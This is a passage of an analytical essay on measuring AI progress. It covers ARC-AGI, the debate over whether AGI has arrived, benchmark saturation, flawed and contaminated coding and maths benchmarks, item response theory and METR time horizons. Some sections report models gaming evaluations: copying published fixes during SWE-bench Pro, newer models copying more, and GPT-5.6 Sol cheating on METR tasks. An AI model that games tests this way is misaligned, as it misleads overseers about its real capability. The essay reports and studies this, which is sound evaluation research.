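Chollet's broader claim about scale has held up better. Chollet (2025) wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, an abstract for a talk, that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". ARC Prize reports that models without a reasoning stage still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. But this was a limit of pretraining alone, and o3 had already got past it with a different method.

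Marcus's and LeCun's arguments are harder to check. Goldfeder and colleagues propose a measure, the speed of learning, but don't say what speed by what date would prove them wrong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mainly dispute what the present evidence shows.

### When moving the goalposts is fair

People often accuse sceptics of naming a new missing ability each time AI passes a test. Patel thinks "some amount of goal post shifting is justified". If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concluded that his old idea of what such work requires had been too narrow.

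This is a fair correction if systems that pass the old test fail at something it was supposed to predict. ARC Prize's *Results* include a clear case from November 2026. Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Both tests are meant to measure how well systems handle unfamiliar problems, so ARC-AGI-2 evidently missed something. Some of the gap could come from the harness, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

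The sceptic also has to name the new ability and say what would count as success before seeing the next result. ARC Prize did both for ARC-AGI-3. It defined beating the test as matching human efficiency on games the system had never seen. When Astra did so with the adapter, ARC Prize admitted that its expectation had been wrong.

ARC Prize describes the gap between AI and AGI as a moving target, and it has built each test so far from tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. It would lose the argument if it ran out of such tasks. It is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself, which may be harder to defend because most people can't do either. If AI failed such a test, that would show a limit of AI, but not that AI lacks an ability ordinary people have.

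The same standard applies to people who say AGI has arrived. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's account of the essay for the University of California, they sort the evidence into three tiers: ordinary conversation, expert performance in several fields, and revolutionary discoveries. They think the best models have reached the first two, and few people reach the third. Models make things up, but people also have false memories and are still considered generally intelligent.

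In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story notes that the essay under discussion first defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but later calls it an "anthropocentric bias" to require tasks that need a body. If people who say general intelligence has arrived can exclude the tasks that AI fails, their claim is as hard to refute as that of a sceptic who can always name another missing ability.

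Tim Maudlin objects that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence. A large enough table with a stored reply to every possible message could hold any conversation without being intelligent. The example works as a point about the word "intelligence", but it shows little about capability. There are about 10^94 possible 20-word messages from a vocabulary of 50,000, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Any real system therefore has to work out most of its replies, and people can test how well it does this on new questions.

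Chen's group and Chollet disagree most sharply about learning. Chen's group argues that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good a player as one who took a single year. That is true of chess, but if both now have to learn a different game, the one who learned faster is more likely to do well. For the no-ceiling argument, slow learning only makes training more expensive where developers can supply unlimited practice. It limits progress where practice is scarce, as with a diet trial that takes decades or the habits of one particular office.

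### Does AI now learn from experience?

Patel's argument is about those cases, and the ARC-AGI-3 results bear on it only in part. He had predicted that summaries of past work would be a brittle substitute for memory outside software engineering. His example is a coding agent that undid an improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it. Yet with summaries and retained reasoning, Astra learned almost every game. But the rules of these games are easy to write down, unlike how to play the saxophone or what a podcast's audience likes.

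Astra also learned only within each game. Keeping its reasoning and summarising its history don't change the model, so a fresh copy would have to work out the same game again unless someone gave it the notes. A direct test of Patel's claim would be to give an AI system one job for six months, then compare it with a fresh copy and with a person who started the job on the same day. If the experienced system had improved about as much as the person, it would have the ability Patel says is missing.

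Patel expects gradual progress. In December 2025 he predicted that some company would probably release a first version of continual learning in 2026, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* argues that AI would transform the economy even without continual learning, because people would reorganise work around what the models can do. Patel estimates that if progress stopped at its mid-2025 level, AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment. The two views differ mainly on how far employers can divide jobs into tasks that need no lasting memory.

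## What it means for a benchmark to be saturated

Premise 3, that rising scores show rising capability, is hardest to apply once AI has nearly solved a benchmark, because the scores then have little room left to rise. People can be wrong to take a score of 97% as proof that AI has mastered the task, or to conclude that progress has stopped because several models have almost the same score.

### Saturation, stagnation and the human level

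In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark *saturated* if the best models' scores are near the highest that models can reach on it and so close together that chance could explain the differences. If the scores are that close together but well below the highest reachable score, the benchmark has *stagnated*.

ARC-AGI-3 was stagnant at its launch, when even the best model scored close to zero. Six months later, its scores clearly distinguished the leading models. Stagnation can end when developers find a better method.

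Saturation does not depend on whether models have reached the human level. Suppose people average 70% on a test and the five best models score 75%, 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%. All five beat the human average, but the test still distinguishes between them. Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition partly because many benchmarks have none, or have scores that researchers measured inconsistently.

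### Measuring the crowding

A test is a limited sample of questions, and a model's score would change a little if someone drew a different sample. The *standard error* is the typical size of that change. For a score *s* on *m* questions it is

SE(*s*) = √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*).

Akhtar and colleagues compare the best model's score, *s*₁, with the fifth-best model's, *s*₅. The standard error of the gap between them is

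SE(gap) = √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅))/*m*).

The *normalised gap*, *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE(gap), is the gap divided by this noise, and the saturation index is exp(−*R*²). The index is 1 if the five models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. A value of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation, and at least 0.9 as very high.

The researchers make an unusual choice for *m*. For a test with *n* questions, they use an "effective size" equal to the square root of *n*. The table shows the index for a 1,000-question test on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92%, using their effective size, the full 1,000, and an effective size of 1, which ignores the test's length.

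| Effective size | Standard error of the gap | *R* | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (*n*^0) | 34.8 points | 0.09 | 0.99 | Very high |
| 31.6 (*n*^0.5) | 6.2 points | 0.48 | 0.79 | High |
| 1,000 (*n*^1) | 1.1 points | 2.73 | 0.0006 | Very low |

The models and their scores are the same in every row, so the label depends heavily on how one models the noise. As a practical compromise, the researchers used the square root of the number of questions. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and with the full number, the largest would hardly ever count as saturated. If the 1,000 questions are independent, though, the standard calculation would use all 1,000.

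Even a margin of error based on the benchmark's full size can overstate the noise in a comparison between two models, because both answer the same questions. The best model fails 50 of them and the fifth-best fails 80. If those 80 include all of the 50, the fifth-best model did worse on 30 questions and better on none, which is very unlikely to be luck.

When Akhtar and colleagues switched from the square root to the full size, only 11 of their 60 benchmarks (18.3%) kept the same label. The order from least to most saturated changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. I'd therefore trust the index for ranking benchmarks by saturation, but not for labeling any one of them saturated.

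The index also measures only how close the top scores are to each other, not how close they are to the ceiling. On the same 1,000 questions, scores of 40% and 37% give an index of 0.94, higher than the 0.79 for 95% and 92%, because scores near the middle vary more by chance. The researchers use the best score so far as their estimate of the ceiling, so by definition the top model has always reached it. They acknowledge that a very high index is therefore compatible with stagnation.

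### What sixty benchmarks have in common

By this index, 29 of the 60 text-based benchmarks in the study have high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. Of the properties the researchers tested, a benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation, though both this result and the count of saturated benchmarks are less informative than they sound.

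Age alone has a small effect on saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, against 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. The effect of age is more consistent in a model that also accounts for the benchmarks' other properties. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually optimise for a fixed target, but more generations of better models have also been tested on older benchmarks.

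Part of the effect of size comes from the formula itself. If the test in the example had 10,000 questions and the scores stayed at 95% and 92%, the index would fall from 0.79 to 0.48. Longer tests do separate models better, but the study would have found some effect of size even if size made no difference to the scores.

The study found no detectable benefit from keeping test questions private, which is surprising because secrecy is the obvious defence against models learning the answers. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If half of public benchmarks were saturated and secrecy cut that to a quarter, there would still be about a 26% chance that two or more of four private benchmarks were saturated, making them look no better than the public ones. So the finding gives little reason to publish the answers. Open-ended questions also did no better than multiple choice, and that comparison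 was much more balanced, with 31 benchmarks against 28. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age.

### Ceilings made by faulty questions

Faulty questions, like a judge's errors, can create a false plateau, because even a perfect system fails a question whose checker rejects the correct answer.

This seemed to be happening to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs for AI to fix. In six months the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the instructions. In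 another, the instructions describe one bug, but the tests check fixes for three.

If nobody could pass those 82 tasks, the ceiling would be 83.6%. It could be lower, because the engineers audited only 138 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI had created this version of the test to remove such faults, and three experts had checked every task. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier, lower error estimate of 5% to 10%.

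But scores went well past 83.6%. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, which no longer tests new models, lists a best score of 97.0% on 1 September 2026, or 15 failures in 500 tasks. Unless someone had repaired the tests in the meantime, the model passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that the engineers had considered extremely difficult or impossible.

Mathematics benchmarks have the same problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems, which expert mathematicians had written and vetted. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it corrected 12 of 50 problems and removed 7. If each of those errors made the official answer wrong, a perfect mathematician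 would have scored 62% on the original Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, but on the original set the same ability might have looked like a plateau at around 60%.

### How to pass a broken task

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An AI-assisted pipeline found 200 broken tasks and human reviewers found 249.

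A model can score 80.3% on a benchmark where 30% of the tasks are broken only if it passes some of the broken ones. That score means 587 passes and 144 failures. If 200 tasks are broken, the model must have passed at least 56 of them, and if 249 are broken, at least 105. The true numbers are probably higher, because the model is unlikely to have passed every sound task.

Part of the answer is that some broken tasks are too easy because their tests don't cover everything the instructions ask for, so an incomplete fix passes. The pipeline identified this as the main fault in about 30 tasks, and the human reviewers did so in about 69. By either count, the model also passed at least 26 tasks that were broken in some other way, so lenient tests can't be the whole explanation.

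A model can pass an unfairly strict test by guessing what the original programmer did. If the tests require a function with a particular name, the model may be able to infer the name from naming habits in the rest of the code. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, calls this reading the maintainers' minds. It found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable as written.

A model may also already know the answer. Researchers call it *contamination* when a test's questions or answers were in the model's training data. OpenAI first noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company's engineers had judged almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter that the instructions didn't mention, and the model recalled in its reasoning which version of the software had introduced it.

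OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task, for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the instructions. Google's model needed only a task's identification number. This shows that the models had been trained on some of the tasks, but we can't tell from the published examples what share of the score came from memory.

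Models can also look up the answer during the test, because the tasks come from public projects whose programmers have already published the fixes. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a leading model had copied the published solution word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked its access to the website that hosted the solutions, it still solved 237 of these tasks, or about two thirds. The other 114 make up almost 16% of the benchmark. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain also found widespread copying on SWE-bench Pro, with newer models generally copying more than older ones. Jain works for Cursor, which sells a coding tool and competes with some of the companies whose models he tested.

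Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. They counted each under its main defect:

| Defect | Tasks | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| The grading software or test environment fails | 247 | Correct work fails |
| The tests require something the instructions leave out | 141 | Correct work fails |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Correct work fails |
| The tests miss part of the job | 34 | Incomplete work passes |
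| The instructions give away the solution | 22 | The task is too easy |
| Other | 21 | Varies |

This is 66% of the benchmark, far more than OpenAI's 30%, mainly because the researchers counted every task they changed individually. For 223 tasks they changed only grading files, for instance to stop a script from running a whole project's tests and crashing. Many of these tasks could probably be passed before the changes.

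They then tested models on the remaining 642 tasks without internet access. Claude Opus 5 solved all but four (99.4%). Faulty tests had therefore lowered earlier scores, and copying had raised them. It is hard to say which effect was larger, because the models had also improved in the meantime.

The repaired benchmark also shows the weakness of the saturation index. The fifth-best system scored 95.6%, which gives an index of 0.47, so the benchmark counts as only "moderately" saturated even though the best system has almost nothing left to solve.

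### Does the test measure what people think it measures?

Even a test with perfect questions and no leaks may measure something narrower than its name suggests. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences, gives the example of a test of "intelligence". A model that does well on the test is in some sense intelligent if the test has high construct validity, but if validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading.

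SWE-bench has this problem, since the people who maintain the software would reject many of the fixes that pass its tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects judged five models' fixes for 95 of the 500 issues. They also reviewed the original human fixes, as a baseline for how strict they were. Four maintainers are a small sample, but they do this job every day, and their verdict is much closer to what an employer cares about than a passed test is.

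Saturation can be a good time to check a benchmark's validity, since researchers no longer need it to rank the best models. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) did this with CORE-Bench, in which an AI agent has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Agents had saturated the hardest level, so the paper corrected faults in the tasks and added 19 new tasks, mostly from fields such as physics and engineering that the original had left out. If agents did equally well on the new tasks, that would support the claim that they can reproduce research in more fields. But 19 tasks give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points for an agent that scores 80%.

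### Why flawed benchmarks still drove progress

Surprisingly, benchmarks have been useful despite their many flaws. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book about them, accepts nearly all the usual criticisms. In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should lock a test away and use it rarely. Machine learning advanced even though researchers put their tests on the internet and competed on them for years.

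Hardt's explanation is that benchmarks are much better at ranking models than at measuring them. In the 2010s researchers developed image-recognition systems on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they tried the same systems on other collections, the accuracy figures changed but the systems' ranking mostly stayed the same. Researchers also built ImageNot, a collection of messy web pictures that was the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the main systems of the period on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet.

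A benchmark can rank models correctly even when some of its official answers are wrong. If 15% of them are wrong, a model that should score 90% scores 76.5% and one that should score 80% scores 68%, so the better model is still ahead. FrontierMath seems to fit this pattern, since Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar.

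Contamination can reverse a ranking because it doesn't affect every model equally. Suppose model A can solve 60% of a test's problems and model B 65%, but A has memorised the answers to a quarter of the test. A then scores 25% + 75% × 60% = 70% and overtakes B. Hardt proposes training every model on the same practice material just before the test, so that they are all equally prepared.

He sees two more threats to rankings of language models. People now often combine many tests into one ranking, and such a ranking can change for irrelevant reasons. Suppose the model with the best average rank wins, and model A leads because it beats model B on two tests and loses to B on a third. Now add two weak models that rank below both on the first two tests but between B and A on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2, while B's are 2, 2 and 1, an average of 1.67. B now leads, although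 neither A nor B has changed.

The other threat is that people are running out of ways to grade models that outperform them. Using one model to judge another doesn't help much, because model judges favour their own answers. Statistical corrections can remove this bias, but if the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-graded answers would. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt sees benchmarking as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

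### What to infer from saturation

If Hardt is right, a benchmark's ranking of models is more reliable than its absolute scores, which were never very trustworthy. Saturation makes the differences between the best models too small to distinguish from noise, so only the absolute scores remain. Saturation alone therefore doesn't show that AI has mastered the task, has reached a plateau, or is still progressing.

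Suppose 3% of a test's official answers are wrong and this year's best model scores 97%. Next year's best model will also score 97% whether it is vastly more capable or exactly as capable, so the test can't distinguish these cases. To claim mastery, one would need to know that the test is valid, its answers are correct and the models hadn't seen them. To claim a plateau, one would need to show that the same models have also stopped improving on sound tests where they still have room to improve. A claim of continued progress needs rising scores on such a test.

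The climb before saturation is better evidence for premise 3 than the final score. Newer models rank above older ones on test after test, and faulty questions can't easily explain this, since they are as hard for the new models as for the old. Contamination could explain part of it, because newer models have had more chance to learn the answers and are better at looking them up. I still think the climb as a whole is real, mainly because Claude Opus 5 solved nearly all of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro without internet access. It couldn't look up the fixes online, though it could have remembered some from its training.

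### Better tests and what they cost

Repairing a benchmark takes a lot of skilled work. Dan and colleagues had 23 engineers spend a total of 404 hours judging 200 flagged tasks, about two hours per task. Whenever a task's instructions were repaired, a second engineer who had not seen the original had to solve the task from the new text alone. The team discarded 89 tasks, and the best system scored close to the maximum on the rest.

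More questions would distinguish the best models more reliably, but the noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. A test would need about 3,800 questions to tell a model that scores 99.4% from one that scores 99.0% with the usual 95% confidence, assuming the two scores are independent. Running that many is expensive when each question is a software project. A single run by one agent on *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a reduced version of the benchmark, cost about $464.

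Harder questions leave the best systems more room to improve, but there are usually few of them. Dan and colleagues selected 51 hard tasks on which systems scored from 52.9% to 98.0%. The second- and third-best systems scored 92.2% and 90.2%, a difference of one task.

Blocking the internet prevents copying, but it makes the test less like the job, since programmers look things up all the time. Private questions make it harder for models to learn the answers, but outsiders can't check the questions for errors and have to trust whoever has access. OpenAI, for example, paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

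Akhtar and colleagues recommend replacing questions regularly and deciding in advance when to retire a test. But when the questions change, researchers can no longer compare this year's scores directly with last year's. Retiring a test also makes progress harder to track. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions. That protects the ranking but ends a series of scores that people could have compared over time.

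Experts can grade work that has no answer key. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians who met at Harvard for two days to review AI-written proofs, which normally takes half a year or more per proof. They accepted proofs with minor, easily repaired flaws, but some proofs were so borderline that the final scores depended partly on chance. Formal proofs of open problems avoid such judgement, though Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* warns that the benchmark's 68 problem statements may contain errors, since AI wrote 18 of them and the staff are not Lean experts.

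The easiest improvement is to publish the uncertainty with every score, as Akhtar and colleagues also recommend. Readers could then see when a new record improves on the old one by too little to be meaningful. Scores on a nearly solved test would still have little room to rise, so some researchers prefer scales with no maximum score.

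## Measuring progress on scales that have no top score

OpenAI's models improved quickly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from law to astronomy, and then seemed to level off. According to Lee, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2% in 2025. Over those last two years, the best models went from doing programming tasks that take a skilled person about four minutes to doing tasks that take about three hours, as of August 2025. Anyone who followed only MMLU would have missed this improvement and concluded that progress had nearly ended.

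### Why a percentage score bends

*Item response theory* explains how a score can flatten while ability keeps rising. Exam designers use it to compare people who have taken different exams. Its logistic model gives the probability that a test taker answers a question correctly:

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the test taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test takers. When ability equals difficulty, *P* is 50%.

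Suppose every question on a test has *a* = 2 and the same difficulty, and the best model gains one unit of ability each year. The table gives its score on a perfect test and on a test more like MMLU, where guessing earns 25% and errors in the answer key limit even a perfect model to about 93%.

| Ability minus difficulty (θ − *b*) | Score on a perfect test | Score with guessing and faulty answers |
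|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 26% |
| −1 | 12% | 33% |
| 0 | 50% | 59% |
| 1 | 88% | 85% |
| 2 | 98% | 92% |

On the perfect test, the yearly gains are 10, 38, 38 and 10 points. Ability rises at the same rate throughout, but the score seems to accelerate and then plateau. A curve that steepens or flattens on one test is therefore no evidence that ability has sped up or stopped rising.

A harder test can help tell the difference. If its questions are two units more difficult, its scores rise from 2% to 12% to 50% over the same two years in which scores on the first test rise from 50% to 88% to 98%. If ability had stopped rising, scores on both tests would have stayed the same.

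### Joining many tests into one scale

The same formula lets researchers compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test and model C scores 88% on a hard one. Model B took both and scored 98% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. If *a* = 2 on both tests, B's ability is two units above the easy test's difficulty and equal to the hard test's. The hard test is therefore two units harder. A's ability equals the easy test's difficulty, and C's is one unit above the hard test's, so C is three units above A.

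Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* applies this idea to a large collection of benchmarks. It uses all the available scores to estimate every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together. The formula contains only differences in ability, so the zero point and the size of a point can be chosen freely. Epoch AI set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. One point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. It isn't a percentage, and a model with 160 points isn't twice as capable as one with 80.

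Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The gain was about 10 points a year in the first period and about 16 in the second. Many of the separate benchmarks levelled off in those years, but the index shows no plateau because researchers kept adding harder ones.

The speed-up may be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI found acceleration in three measures of AI progress, but they concentrate on programming and mathematics, where AI companies can easily train models using automatic checks of their answers. Progress had not accelerated in the same way on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools. That comparison is weak because only about a year of its data predates the first reasoning models. Infobae's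 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worries the index it used to study progress at Anthropic could also exaggerate the improvement, because its tasks are easy to verify.

Even a perfectly straight line on such an index wouldn't tell us how much more useful the models had become. To see why, replace θ with a new measure of ability, *c* = exp(θ), and *b* with *d* = exp(*b*). The formula becomes

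*P* = 1/(1 + (*d*/*c*)^*a*).

The version using *c* predicts exactly the same score as the version using θ for every model on every test. But if θ rises by one unit a year, *c* grows 2.7-fold a year. One researcher could describe progress as steady and another as exponential, and no test score could show that either was wrong.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a broader objection based on this kind of ambiguity. Claiming that AI is improving exponentially, or that it is hitting a wall, requires a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of capability, just as every degree Celsius represents the same difference in temperature. The essay argues that no such scale exists for AI, and that a small gain on a benchmark can reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse.

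This seems right, because the value of a gain depends on the job. If a system searches for new antibiotics, going from 0% to 1% success could transform medicine, while going from 90% to 91% would hardly matter. A system that controls a driverless car may be useless until its success rate is within a fraction of a percent of 100%. The index can still be used to rank models and to detect when gains on it are slower than before.

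### Human working time as a unit

METR's time horizon uses a unit that people understand. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) described the procedure in a March analysis of its own method:

1. METR assembles about 230 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.
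2. Skilled people attempt the tasks under timed conditions. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If METR has no successful time, a researcher estimates the length.
3. The model attempts each task, typically eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails.
4. A program fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to task length.

The curve is

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*))),

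where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope. This is the item-response formula again, with ln *h* as the ability and ln *t* as the difficulty. The Epoch index works out how hard a test is from the scores of AI models, whereas METR takes the difficulty of a task from people, and this is why its results come in minutes and hours.

The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a blog post about the original study, reports that how long a task takes people strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. The link can be weaker on other benchmarks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

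Once the program has fitted the curve, one can read off the horizon at any success rate. At 80% it is

*h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon is often far shorter than the 50% one. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply a β of about 0.58. A curve with that β predicts 30% success on 20-hour tasks, and 95% only on tasks shorter than two minutes.

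A horizon of five hours means that the model has an even chance of completing work that would take a person five hours. The model itself usually finishes much faster. People often take the horizon to be the length of time an AI system can work on its own, a misreading that METR (2026) corrected in January.

### A scale that outgrew its tasks

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), a new version of the measurement with 228 tasks instead of 170. The table gives some of the 50% horizons METR (2026) published then, followed by a later figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

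| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The last figure dates from after 3 March, when METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the January figures for the newest models are probably a little high.

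METR's estimate of the doubling time for horizons depends on the starting point. It was 196 days since 2019 (3.6-fold growth a year), 131 days since 2023 (7-fold) and 89 days since 2024 (17-fold). The estimate also depends on the tasks. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 had been 109 days, or about 10-fold growth a year. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which changed the trend.

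By then, few tasks remained that the models failed. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and none took more than 30 hours. A horizon is easy to estimate when a model succeeds at short tasks and fails at long ones. Once it passes most of the long ones too, the estimate depends on extending the curve beyond the data to the point where it would cross 50%.

Suppose the longest tasks take 20 hours, and each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.82, roughly the average in METR's original study. A model that passes 70% of the 20-hour tasks then has a horizon of about 53 hours. At 80% the horizon is about 99 hours, and at 90% about 253. Each extra ten percentage points on this handful of tasks at least roughly doubles the horizon.

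METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview soon reached the edge of the range, with a horizon of roughly 16 hours. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* notes METR's warning that measurements at this level are noisy.

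Reward hacking made the problem worse in June, when METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimated horizon was 11 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

An employer who wants the work done would count cheating as a failure. But counting it that way may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Leaving out the cheated attempts overstates its ability if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't do. The three readings differ by a factor of about 25, which is larger than the whole increase from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6.

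### Longer tasks in November 2026

METR acknowledged in its February progress report that it needed much longer tasks, and it released them with its November update. The new suite, TH2, includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original. Others are more open-ended, including the judgement tasks on which models still do poorly. The doubling time is reportedly about 3.6 months, compared with about four months on the original chart.

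That difference is too small to count as an acceleration. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis of earlier METR data, estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a credible interval from 3.7 to 5.1. Changing the tasks can also shift the trend by more than that difference, as it did in January.

It is also harder to find out how long people would need for the new tasks. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to attempt one of these tasks. Even in TH1.1, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Newsroom America describes the lengths of the new tasks as estimates too.

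METR's March analysis found that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length, so a task listed at 40 hours could easily take 10 or 160. Single timed attempts are only slightly better, with about 80% falling within a factor of three. These errors partly cancel out over many tasks, but some of the tasks listed as longest are probably there because somebody overestimated them. METR roughly calculates that correcting for this noise could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

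In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) points to a bias in the opposite direction. METR averages the times of people who succeed and ignores those who fail. If slower people tend to give up, the task looks shorter than it would be for a typical person. Accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

Neither bias changes the trend much. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If METR had hired unusually fast people, so that every task seemed to take half as long as it should, every model's horizon would be half its proper length, but the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's would be the same.

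An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, it would most underestimate how long the longest tasks take, and so underestimate how fast horizons are growing. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

### What the critics object to

Some critics think METR has too few tasks at the lengths that matter. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes an estimate based on 14 samples, and gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an early example of the problem. The model succeeded at about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because the model had failed every task lasting two to four hours. With so few tasks, a company could raise its model's horizon considerably by training for a small number of them.

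METR accepts much of this. It calls the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, and TH1.1 raised the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

A small group of tasks still made a large difference. METR has published about 15% of its tasks, and when it left them out, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from almost 12 hours to about 7. Nearly all of the drop came from tasks that involve optimising AI research code. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply very good at this kind of work.

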